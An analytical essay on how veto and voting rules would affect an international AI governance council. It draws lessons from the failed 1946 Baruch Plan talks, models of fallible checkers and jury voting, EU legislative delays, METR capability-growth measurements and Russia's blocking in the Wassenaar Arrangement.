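The veto was an issue before the atomic talks opened. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow that the UN should set up an atomic energy commission. The Soviet Union insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union could veto anything it disliked in the Security Council, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

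Acheson then chaired a committee to decide what the United States should propose. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, wrote the plan, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied its main idea. An international authority would run the activities that could lead to a bomb and license the safer ones. Any uranium plant the authority didn't run would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether a government wanted it for electricity or for weapons.

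The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, did not cover punishment or, therefore, the veto. Its drafters didn't want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. They expected a serious violation to lead to war and were counting on having time to respond. They estimated that a country that seized the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat.

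Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan, put the warning time at three months to a year and thought new technology might shorten it. He wanted punishment to be certain, which meant removing the veto, because a permanent member of the Security Council could use it to block its own punishment. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions, which they considered unworkable, but Truman sided with Baruch.

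On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His proposed ban on vetoes applied only to atomic energy, and only to punishment for serious violations such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or deliberately obstructing its work. Delegates applauded the speech but complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic", according to TIME's *Faces to the Sun*.

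Gromyko replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament before control. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any atomic bombs (about half a dozen, by Goldschmidt's count), so it would have disarmed first, with no way to check on other countries. Gromyko also said the veto should stay "in any circumstances", the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

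### Six months of talks and a vote of ten to nothing

French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to steer the talks towards technical questions, where agreement looked easier. They had some success when a scientific committee with Soviet members agreed unanimously that international control was technically feasible. But the American delegation kept returning to the veto, and a memorandum that summer spelled out the proposed ban in more detail.

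The memorandum also offered a way around the veto. The UN Charter allows countries to defend themselves against an "armed attack" without waiting for the Security Council, and the Americans suggested defining that phrase to include some preparations for an atomic attack. Article XII of the November 2025 draft similarly lets a country act against a serious violation without the council's permission. Both approaches make a veto over punishment less valuable and leave each country to judge for itself when force is justified.

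By autumn, Baruch had critics on his own side, but he still pressed for a vote. Acheson told Ross that the emphasis on enforcement had led to "an insoluble problem", that one of Baruch's own associates was sick of the subject, and that the British didn't really agree with the American position.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss called the veto the only major point of disagreement and the result a triumph for the American plan. Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, voted for the report but said he had hoped different wording might win unanimous support.

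The vote settled very little, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Baruch soon resigned. In February 1947 Gromyko proposed amendments that appeared to accept international management of atomic plants, but two weeks later he denounced such management as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". In June the Soviet Union proposed a weaker scheme, in which an international commission would inspect plants periodically and recommend any punishment to the Security Council. The majority found this inadequate. In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

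### Did the veto clause cause the failure?

Some writers give the clause a large share of the blame. Bernhard Bechhoefer, on whose history of the negotiations the US Congress study relies heavily, argued that Moscow saw it as an attack on the whole postwar settlement. He thought the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", over great-power politics instead of the details of atomic control. Shils thought a deal had looked possible in June, in which the United States might have dropped the more offensive parts of the veto ban in return for Soviet acceptance of the main control system. Instead, the United States kept attention on the veto when it most needed a conciliatory mood.

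Bechhoefer also believed the Americans should have explored Gromyko's offer of majority voting for inspection bodies. The study dates that offer to 1947 and blames Baruch for ignoring it. Baruch had resigned by then, but Gromyko had used nearly the same words before the vote in December 1946, so the criticism still has some merit.

The evidence for other causes is stronger. Goldschmidt, who was there, thought the two positions looked irreconcilable from the start. The Soviet Union kept the locations of its factories and bases secret as protection against an American atomic attack. The United States wanted Soviet territory opened to inspectors before it gave up its bombs, which it relied on to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Each government asked the other to give up its main protection first. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that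 others couldn't arm.

The Soviet government may not have wanted an agreement. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union's first reactor started up on Christmas Eve 1946, six days before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) concludes that Stalin, close to having his own bomb, would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, comes with the more cautious judgement that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable.

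The 1947 talks are also evidence against the veto being the main cause. They moved on to ownership, management and inspection, and the Soviet Union rejected the majority's plans for those as well. By August the two sides still disagreed about the veto and about four other issues that dropping the veto ban would not have settled: safeguards, the number of treaties, the order of the stages, and whether the agency could do weapons research.

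*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and that seems right. Bechhoefer and Shils may still be correct that the clause did harm, since it used up goodwill and let the dispute over the veto obscure the deeper dispute over inspection. An American concession on the veto would probably not have produced a treaty, but it might have shown sooner whether the Soviet Union would ever admit inspectors.

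The 1946 case is also an imperfect precedent for vetoes over technical security decisions, because the veto dispute was mainly about punishment. The American plan left administrative decisions to the agency, and by December Gromyko accepted majority voting on inspection work in "appropriate" cases. He never said which cases those were, so the concession may have been small. The November 2025 draft's veto over challenge inspections could give the United States and China more protection than Gromyko was demanding by the end of 1946.

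### What Washington and Beijing might accept now

Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to obey binding orders from an international AI body. In September, the White House science adviser warned against global governance, objecting to the whole idea of such a body. A veto might be necessary to win over a government with that view, but it would hardly be enough.

China has been friendlier to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI, and China later proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. But supporting an institution does not mean China would let its inspectors halt work in a Chinese data centre. The Soviet Union's 1947 plan also called for "strict international control". The planned US-Chinese channel for handling AI incidents is far more modest than either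 2025 draft.

Some conditions for an agreement are better than in 1946. Neither country has a monopoly on advanced AI, so neither would have to disarm alone while the other kept its secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe also judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in the 1940s and that their interests were less directly opposed. But they expected AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons, partly because private companies develop it and it has many more civilian uses. They also pointed out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which a larger lead in AI stops being useful. A government that hoped to gain a permanent lead from one secret training run would have a strong reason to cheat and little reason to care about later votes.

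### A pact that does not need trust

Because the United States and China distrust each other, Scher and colleagues rely on inspections instead of promises. The model by Maggi and Morelli helps to show what this does for the voting rule. They assume that members always see who cheated. If inspectors catch a cheat only with probability $d$, and the others impose an extra penalty worth $P$ when they do, the condition for majority voting becomes

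$$\theta_H - B \;\le\; d\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,U(q^*) + P\right).$$

For the same five governments with no extra penalty, majority voting needs a $\delta$ of 0.88 if inspectors always catch cheats, and about 0.94 if they catch only half. Good inspection can therefore partly replace a veto, because governments can safely leave more decisions to a majority when they can catch one another more reliably. A veto over inspections is especially harmful because it weakens the inspections that would let governments give up their other vetoes.

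Penalties can also make up for members' impatience. With $\delta$ at 0.8, majority voting fails unless the penalty is worth at least 0.31 when inspectors catch every cheat, or 1.01 when they catch half. But members have to believe the penalty will follow. Baruch wanted to guarantee it by removing the veto, and Acheson replied that no treaty could guarantee action against a great power. Penalties a country can impose alone, such as refusing to sell chips, are more believable than a promise by every member to go to war.

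Smaller, more frequent steps would also help. Suppose a government values something a year away at 80 percent of its value today. If the council votes once a year, $\delta$ is 0.8, and majority voting fails in the example unless there is an extra penalty. If the council splits each yearly cut into four quarterly ones, the amount a government saves by defying one vote and the value to it of each later vote both fall to a quarter of what they were. But the next vote is only three months away, so $\delta$ rises to about 0.95, which is enough for majority voting to work even if inspectors catch only half of all cheats.

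## How a veto changes the number of wrong decisions

A government that expects to win most votes might still want a veto because it doubts the experts' judgement. The American consultants of 1946 trusted denatured fuel too much, and the staff of an AI body might cut a compute threshold because of a faulty test. A government with a veto could block that mistaken cut, but it could also block a correct one.

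The standard model of this trade-off comes from an economics paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), which compares two ways of organizing people who judge projects imperfectly. In a "hierarchy", they review each project in turn, and it goes ahead only if all of them approve. In a "polyarchy", they review projects in parallel, and one approval is enough. Letting any one person veto a project gives the same results as a hierarchy.

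The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones. This holds under any definition of good and bad, provided that each checker sometimes accepts bad projects and sometimes rejects good ones. The United States and China may disagree about which cuts are worthwhile, but by either government's definition, a second veto will stop more worthwhile cuts and more that are not worthwhile.

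### One hundred invented proposals

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the technical body makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound (the world would be better off adopting them, even counting their drawbacks) and 20 are unsound. Each veto holder blocks a sound proposal with probability 0.2 and an unsound one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. With $n$ holders, $80 \times 0.8^n$ sound proposals and $20 \times 0.4^n$ unsound ones pass on average.

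| Veto holders | Sound proposals that pass | Unsound proposals that pass | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 64 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 51 | 3 | 32 |
| 3 | 41 | 1.3 | 40 |
| 5 | 26 | 0.2 | 54 |
| 15 | 3 | Almost none | 77 |

Every added veto raises the total number of wrong decisions, because most of the proposals were sound to begin with. A veto can still be worthwhile if adopting an unsound proposal does much more harm than losing a sound one. Let $L$ be the harm from adopting an unsound proposal and $G$ the benefit lost when a sound one fails. Giving $n$ governments a veto is better than having no veto if

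$$\frac{L}{G} > \frac{80\,(1-0.8^n)}{20\,(1-0.4^n)}.$$

Two veto holders stop 16.8 unsound proposals and 28.8 sound ones, so their vetoes are worthwhile only if adopting an unsound proposal is at least 1.7 times as bad as losing a sound one. Going from two holders to five stops only 3 more unsound proposals and another 25 sound ones, so the added vetoes are worthwhile only if adopting an unsound proposal is at least 8 times as bad.

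The price of each further veto doubles. A sound proposal is twice as likely as an unsound one to get past any given holder (0.8 against 0.4), so each new holder has fewer mistakes left to catch. The $n$th veto is worth adding only if

$$\frac{L}{G} > \frac{4}{3} \times 2^{\,n-1},$$

which comes to 2.7 for the second holder and 21 for the fifth. If an unsound adoption were ten times as bad as a lost sound proposal, three holders would be best. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) takes up the same question for hierarchies in general, asking how many levels of approval they should have.

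### When the checkers disagree

A veto is only one way to use a second opinion. Sah and Stiglitz point out that when two checkers both review every project, the choice of rule matters only if they disagree. In the example, two governments would disagree on 25.6 sound proposals and 9.6 unsound ones. All of these would fail if either government could veto, but would pass if both had to object to block a proposal, bringing the total approved to 77 sound and 13 unsound.

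Joint objection is therefore better than no check when $L/G$ is above 0.44, and individual vetoes are better than joint objection only when it is above 2.7. A drafter who thinks the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad should let the two governments overrule the experts only when both object.

Larger councils can use better voting rules. If four votes out of five are enough, 59 sound proposals and 1.7 unsound ones pass, which is more sound proposals and fewer unsound ones than with two vetoes. Under the September draft's simple majority of fifteen, nearly all 80 sound proposals would pass, along with about 4 unsound ones. A two-thirds majority would pass 75 sound proposals and 0.7 unsound ones. In a vote, the other governments usually outweigh one government's mistake, whereas a veto lets that mistake block a sound proposal.

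The figures for fifteen members are too optimistic, because few governments could assess a new training method by themselves and many would probably follow an ally.

### Checkers who rely on one another

The example also assumes that the number of veto holders doesn't affect how strict each government is. Sah and Stiglitz found that when checkers choose their own standards, those in a hierarchy are more lenient, because each knows that someone else is checking too. If two veto holders relax and each blocks only 10 percent of sound proposals and 40 percent of unsound ones, 65 sound and 7 unsound proposals pass, about the same as with one careful veto holder. The experts might also relax if they expect governments to catch their mistakes.

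This leniency can favour vetoes. In one special case, where good and bad projects had equal stakes and checkers set their own standards, the hierarchy did better than the polyarchy whenever more than half the projects were good. That condition would hold for a technical body that is right 80 percent of the time. But the checkers in that hierarchy all tried to maximise the organisation's total benefit, which rival governments are unlikely to do.

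Sah and Stiglitz also suggest that a hierarchy would have to offer larger rewards to get the same effort from inventors, because it accepts fewer of their projects. Technical staff may similarly stop working on proposals they expect to be vetoed, and those abandoned proposals would never appear in a count of vetoes.

### Governments with the same bad information

If the two veto holders are close allies who share intelligence and always reach the same view, they act as one checker. In that case 64 sound and 8 unsound proposals pass, the same numbers as with a single veto.

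Vetoes work less well if the governments rely on the same information as the experts. Any unsound proposal that reaches the council has already misled the technical body. If a faulty test exaggerated the power of a new training method, a government that reads only the experts' report will see the same exaggerated result. If each of two holders blocks 30 percent of unsound proposals instead of 60, and still blocks 20 percent of sound ones, the break-even ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.8. If they block both kinds equally often, the ratio rises to 4, and their vetoes are no better than chance at singling out unsound proposals.

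Sah (1991) observed in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that a person usually extracts only part of the relevant information from limited data, so a second reader of the same data may notice what the first missed. But if AI companies supply most of the evidence, as Komaitis fears, the experts and the governments may all be relying on one company's mistake.

A veto might encourage governments to collect better evidence of their own, since their decision would count for more. But *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) cites earlier work by Nicola Persico, who found that unanimity is best for this purpose only if the information available to each member is precise enough. The United States and China, with large AI industries and intelligence services, are more likely to meet that condition than a small state with neither.

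### Governments that vote by interest

A government may also block a proposal it believes is technically right because the proposal would hurt its leading company or its armed forces. Suppose that each of two veto holders has a 30 percent chance of opposing a proposal for such reasons, and otherwise judges it as before. The chance that neither opposes a proposal for these reasons is $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so 25 sound proposals and 1.6 unsound ones pass. The self-interested vetoes stop another 26 sound proposals and another 1.6 unsound ones, a ratio of 16 to 1.

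That ratio is the same as the mix of proposals that would otherwise have passed (51 sound to 3.2 unsound), because interested vetoes block both kinds at the same rate. So the more accurate the experts are, the more harm such vetoes do. The harm could be greater than this, since a cut that slows dangerous development will usually hurt a leading developer more than a pointless cut does. A government would then block sound proposals at a higher rate than unsound ones.

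These vetoes may all be correct from the objecting government's point of view, because a proposal can be good for the world and bad for one country. That may justify giving the country some protection, but it doesn't suggest that vetoes will improve technical decisions.

### Why unanimity can let bad proposals through

A consensus rule may fail to keep out unsound proposals. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows this for juries whose members all want the right verdict but have different pieces of evidence. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror who has seen evidence of innocence may therefore reason that, if the vote matters, the others must have seen evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict. When jurors think this way, unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions as well as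 many wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) gives a small example that fits a council of governments. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of three members receives one piece of evidence, which is right two thirds of the time. A member with negative evidence considers what follows if both of the others vote yes. If their votes reflect positive evidence, the two positive pieces outweigh its negative one, and the odds are two to one that the proposal is good, so it is tempted to vote yes. But if everyone did this, a yes vote would no longer be a sign of positive evidence. As a compromise, members with negative evidence vote yes about 32 percent of the time.

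The same calculation works for larger councils. The majority columns show the results if everyone votes according to the evidence, which is rational under majority rule in this example.

| Members | Good proposals that pass under unanimity | Bad proposals that pass under unanimity | Good proposals that pass under majority | Bad proposals that pass under majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 16% | 74% | 26% |
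| 5 | 48% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 15 | 49% | 23% | 91% | 9% |

With three members, unanimity still keeps out more bad proposals than majority voting does. With fifteen, it lets through more than twice as many bad proposals as majority voting and also rejects half the good ones. In this example, a council of two doesn't have this problem. If one government has positive evidence and the other negative, the two cancel out, so neither has a reason to vote against its own evidence. The November draft would have the problem only if its council grew.

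People do vote strategically, at least in part. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports experiments with groups of three and six in which a large fraction of subjects under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction despite private evidence of innocence. But the theory predicted individual votes better than it predicted the groups' verdicts, so the percentages above are more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

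Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors also vote without talking first, whereas diplomats talk at length before they vote. Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, argues that unanimity can work well if jurors can discuss the evidence or try the case again. In Coughlan's model, discussion works only if the jurors want very similar things, and retrials help only if they do no harm, which would not be true for a council facing an urgent danger. Austen-Smith and Feddersen later found that people are especially unlikely to share evidence honestly when they hold vetoes and don't know one another's preferences.

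Bouton and colleagues present a counterargument in the 2014 version of their paper. A government that opposes a proposal out of self-interest has no need to lie about the evidence if it can veto the proposal. Without a veto, it might invent a technical objection to win votes. A veto could therefore make some discussions more honest, provided that the government is willing to admit its real motive.

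### Separating "no" from "veto"

Bouton and colleagues propose giving members three choices: yes, no and veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. A government with weak evidence against a proposal can then vote no without deciding the matter alone, and a government whose vital interests are at stake can still block it. In the three-member example, the council always makes the decision that the combined evidence supports, unless a member vetoes it out of self-interest. Under unanimity, the council picks the better option only about 88 percent as often as it does under this rule.

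They prove that no member is worse off than under ordinary unanimity, which should make the change easier to negotiate. They think the change will probably help, but it might not, because governments might carry on treating every no as a veto.

A drafter could add this rule to a consensus clause in one sentence. But the rule needs at least three members to work, because a majority of two is two, so one member's no would still block any decision. It would not help the council of the United States and China in the November draft.

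### The cost of agreement and the cost of being outvoted

So far the example has counted a lost proposal as a mistake by whoever blocked it, but proposals also fail because governments can't agree on terms. In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the time and effort of reaching a decision against the harm of being outvoted, which is zero under unanimity. They argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want everyone's consent if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

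In practice, agreement becomes much harder to reach as the rule approaches unanimity. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* illustrates this with towns where a fifth of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from 80 percent of them is much easier than from everyone, because an applicant can bypass a few stubborn owners. If the rule required everyone's consent, each owner could demand a share of the whole gain.

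For the same reason, it is easier to win any eight votes on a council of fifteen than all eight on a council of eight. Under unanimity, agreement is easiest when only two governments are bargaining, since each knows that if it refuses, the deal will end and it will lose its own gains. Adding members makes agreement harder, probably at an increasing rate. If the council has vetoes, this supports Scher and colleagues' preference for a small one.

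Posner and Sykes apply the same reasoning to states in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014). They argue, as quoted in *Lit review of some international organisations*, that unanimity fails in two ways. A decision may benefit members as a group but harm one of them, and compensating that member can be hard to arrange. Or a member that would benefit may refuse anyway, hoping to get something in return for its agreement. For example, China might want a lower training ceiling but withhold its vote until the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports.

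Majority voting has the opposite weakness, because a majority can pass a measure that does more harm than good overall as long as the harm falls on the minority. Most members of a fifteen-member council might have no leading AI company, and they could set limits whose costs fell almost entirely on American and Chinese firms. Better experts wouldn't solve this, because members would be disagreeing about who should bear the costs.

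Posner and Sykes see some sense in stricter voting rules for decisions that mainly divide up benefits. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, needs unanimity to distribute benefits but not for most other decisions. When states are dividing money, the risk of unfair treatment is high and a delay wastes relatively little. The same reasoning would apply to an AI council dividing a fixed quota of chips among its members, but not to one deciding whether a training method is dangerous, because a deadlock would leave everyone exposed to the danger.

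An experiment by Glassmann and Sauermann (2012), in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, also suggests that protection from being outvoted can do more harm than good. Subjects played a game about paying for shared benefits, and groups could end up better off under majority rule than under unanimity. The players had much less to lose than a government deciding whether to shut down a data centre.

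### A veto or a second expert review

A second panel of experts will usually catch technical mistakes while blocking fewer sound proposals than a veto would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a review panel makes half as many mistakes as a government does, blocking 10 percent of sound proposals and 80 percent of unsound ones. Then 72 sound and 4 unsound proposals pass. Replacing the panel with two government vetoes would stop 0.8 more unsound proposals but also block 21 more sound ones. That would be worthwhile only if adopting an unsound proposal were at least 26 times as bad as losing a sound one.

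The panel would have to be independent to achieve this. It would need its own access to monitoring data and the means to repeat the technical body's tests, because a panel that reads only the first team's report will share that team's mistakes. Its members also shouldn't report to the director-general whose proposals they judge. Governments could nominate the members, but if the members took instructions from those governments, the panel would function as a set of government vetoes.

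A government veto makes more sense as a filter when the government has evidence that it can't share with the panel. American intelligence might know that a hospital asking for an exemption was a front for a weapons programme, but be unable to say so without exposing a source. Wrongly granting that exemption could also do great harm that is hard to reverse, so losing a few sound exemptions would be acceptable. For a cut to the training ceiling, which the council can reverse within weeks, an unsound decision may well do less harm than the loss of a sound one. If so, even a single veto would not be worth having in the example.

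## How much time a veto costs when AI is advancing quickly

A veto can do harm even if the government using it eventually gives way, because AI keeps improving while the council argues. The amount of harm depends on how fast AI is improving and how long the argument lasts. Researchers have measured the pace of improvement fairly well, but the evidence on how long arguments last comes from older organisations and is much rougher.

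### What grows during a delay

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so a delay of $m$ months multiplies it by

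$$2^{m/3.6}.$$

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in training cost. At that rate, a training ceiling that the council leaves unchanged for $m$ months effectively becomes looser by a factor of $3^{m/12}$.

| Delay | Growth in time horizon | Loosening of a fixed ceiling, at threefold a year | The same, at ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 30 days | 21% | 9% | 20% |
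| Three months | 78% | 32% | 73% |
| One year | About tenfold | Threefold | Ninefold |

The table includes the last column because the threefold figure is a historical trend and may now be too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. If training methods were also improving at twice the old rate, costs would fall ninefold a year. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which would mean costs falling between fourfold and 27-fold a year.

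Ninefold is a guess, since METR measured overall capability, which also rises when developers use more chips. The study is hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Threefold is still the better-supported number, but a drafter should probably treat it as a minimum.

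The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Within that range, the time horizon would grow by 19 to 23 percent in 30 days. But the rate can change. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and at that rate it would have grown by only 10 percent during a 30-day delay.

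### What the percentages leave out

Neither measure shows how dangerous a model is. A model whose time horizon grows from 20 hours to 24 may be no more dangerous, or it may have just become able to break into a well-defended network. A month's delay could therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, and the council probably wouldn't know which.

The level of the time horizon is also much less certain than its growth. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current rate. One reason for the uncertainty is that people rarely attempt the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

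Models are also weaker at work that a computer can't mark automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Dangerous abilities that are easy to check, such as finding flaws in software, may therefore improve as fast as the chart suggests, while harder-to-check ones, such as planning a long political deception, may not.

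METR tests models from companies that face no international ceiling. Progress would be slower under a working treaty, so the time horizon column probably overstates how much AI would advance during a delay. The ceiling columns fit that case better, although a ban on research into training methods would lower their figures too.

A more concrete way to judge a delay is to ask which training runs could finish during it. At full rated speed, a developer needs about 2,900 H100 chips to complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in four days, 390 to complete it in 30 days, and 130 to complete it in three months. A delay of a few days therefore matters mainly if a run is nearly finished or the developer is large. A delay of three months would let many smaller developers start and finish a run.

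### Why disagreement takes time to wear off

Schulz and König, two political scientists, explain why a stricter voting rule should slow decisions with a simple model that places governments on a line according to the policy each prefers. Suppose seven governments prefer training ceilings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 times $10^{23}$ FLOP. Under unanimity, the council can't change any ceiling between 1 and 7, because any change would leave at least one government worse off. If five votes out of seven are enough, the council is unable to change only ceilings between 3 and 5. Schulz and König call this range the "gridlock interval", and they expect decisions to take longer when it is wider, because members must bargain over side payments and favours to change a policy inside it.

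In the AI case, a fixed ceiling moves along the line as training becomes more efficient. If the ceiling starts at $4 \times 10^{23}$ and the compute needed for training falls threefold a year, then after about two and a half months it will be as permissive as $5 \times 10^{23}$ was at the start. From then on, five governments want a cut. All seven want one only when the ceiling becomes more permissive than $7 \times 10^{23}$ was at the start, which happens about six months in. The vetoes therefore delay the cut by about three and a half months.

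More generally, suppose that the most permissive government would accept a ceiling $r$ times as high as the government whose vote would be decisive under a majority rule. If nobody bargains or changes its mind, the veto delays a cut by

$$\frac{\ln r}{\ln 3}\ \text{years}.$$

If $r$ is 3, the delay is a year. At ninefold a year, the delay is six months, but the ceiling loosens just as much before everyone agrees. In this model, the danger depends on how far apart the governments' positions are, so faster progress shortens the deadlock without making it less dangerous.

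### Unanimity and majority voting in the European Union

The best measurements of delay come from the European Union, because its governments pass some laws unanimously and others by qualified majority. The European Commission proposes laws, and ministers from the member states decide on them in the Council. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, collected 5,183 proposals for binding laws made between 1984 and 1994 and counted the days from proposal to decision. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a pending proposal is to pass in the next short interval, so they could include proposals that were still pending when the study ended.

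The median wait was 156 days. Proposals needing unanimity waited an estimated 4.8 times as long or more than those that a majority could pass, after allowing for the subject, the type of law, the year and the role of the European Parliament. No other factor had as large an effect. Most of the difference arose in the first 300 days, after which a proposal's chance of passing was about the same under either rule. One proposal on tax exemptions took 3,626 days, almost ten years.

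Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* applied a similar method to 1,141 directives, which are laws that set a goal and leave each country to write its own rules for reaching it. Between 1974 and 1979, directives open to majority voting took 74 percent less time than those needing unanimity. After 1979 the advantage shrank to 13 percent. Golub blamed this on discord after Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister and began a long fight over Britain's payments to the budget. Majority voting became slower again after the treaty reform of 1993, and Golub suspected a new "veto culture", in which governments sought everyone's agreement even when they could have voted.

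The two teams have argued about their samples ever since. Schulz and König object that directives make up less than a fifth of EU laws. Golub replies that many of the others are routine, such as yearly updates of farm prices. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, tested this by counting the proposals that ministers had discussed instead of approving in a batch. Between the reforms of 1987 and 1993, they discussed 362 regulations and only 129 directives, but these were 16 percent of the regulations and 27 percent of the directives, which gives Golub's reply some support for that period. König also notes that three of Golub's effects changed direction when Golub analysed a larger sample.

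A more serious problem is that governments keep unanimity for sensitive subjects such as tax, which might take longer under any voting rule. Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, tried to solve this by comparing laws whose procedure changed in 2009 with laws whose procedure stayed the same. But where the reform replaced unanimity with majority voting, it also gave the European Parliament more power, which slows decisions down. Häge concluded that it was practically impossible to isolate the effect of the voting rule, and that earlier studies had probably hidden the same problem.

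Later studies have not settled whether majority voting speeds up EU lawmaking. *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (Golub, 2007) called four earlier studies unreliable but still found that majority voting had sped up the most important laws throughout the EU's history. *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union* (Kaveshnikov and Domanov, 2022) studied 1,124 directives from 1990 to 2019 and found that after 2004 the voting rule made no difference to speed.

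If majority voting on an AI limit took 30 days, these estimates would imply very different costs for unanimity.

| Estimate | Time under unanimity | Growth in AI's time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|
| Schulz and König, 1984–94 | 145 days | 150% |
| Golub, 1974–79 | 115 days | 107% |
| Golub, after 1979 | 34 days | 24% |
| Kaveshnikov and Domanov, after 2004 | 30 days | 21% |

Unanimity probably slows decisions, but how much depends on how strongly governments disagree, as the gridlock model predicts. The members of an AI council led by the United States and China would presumably disagree more than EU governments do, so the higher estimates of delay may be more accurate. But EU ministers rarely decide in an emergency, and the United States and China might move faster if they saw the same danger.

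Majority voting can save time even if nobody votes. In *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, Golub and Ovádek (2024) compare the threat of a vote to a nuclear deterrent, which works best if nobody has to use it. They found that the EU's formal voting rules operated as expected in the 1970s, despite a 1966 agreement that supposedly gave every government a veto. If they are right, the September draft's rule of voting 24 hours after the search for consensus begins would also speed up that search.

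Scher and colleagues claim that an agreement can respond faster if fewer governments must approve changes. In the EU, however, Golub found that admitting Greece, Spain and Portugal slowed neither unanimous nor majority decisions, perhaps because new members must accept existing EU law before they join. König considers this explanation speculative, since Golub had no direct measure of what governments wanted. Adding a third or fourth member to an AI council might slow it less than Scher and colleagues fear if the council chose members that already agreed with its aims.

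### When a veto holder does not give way

Russia's behaviour in the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022 shows what can happen when one member keeps objecting. The arrangement's 42 members, including Russia and the United States, agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies, and each member then controls exports under its own law. Adding an item to a list requires consensus.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and many other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement imposed sanctions, Russia began to block new items from the group's export control list. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, reports that several major proposals have failed since then. Wassenaar negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't match each veto to a particular item. But members were discussing quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and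 some later imposed their own controls on the same technologies.

CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes how five countries changed their export controls within a month in 2024. On 6 September the United States expanded its controls on quantum technology, chip-making equipment, an advanced transistor design and additive manufacturing. The Netherlands followed on 7 September with controls on chip-making equipment, and Japan on 8 September with controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and scanning electron microscopes. Finland's new export control law took effect a week later, and Norway added controls on 3 October.

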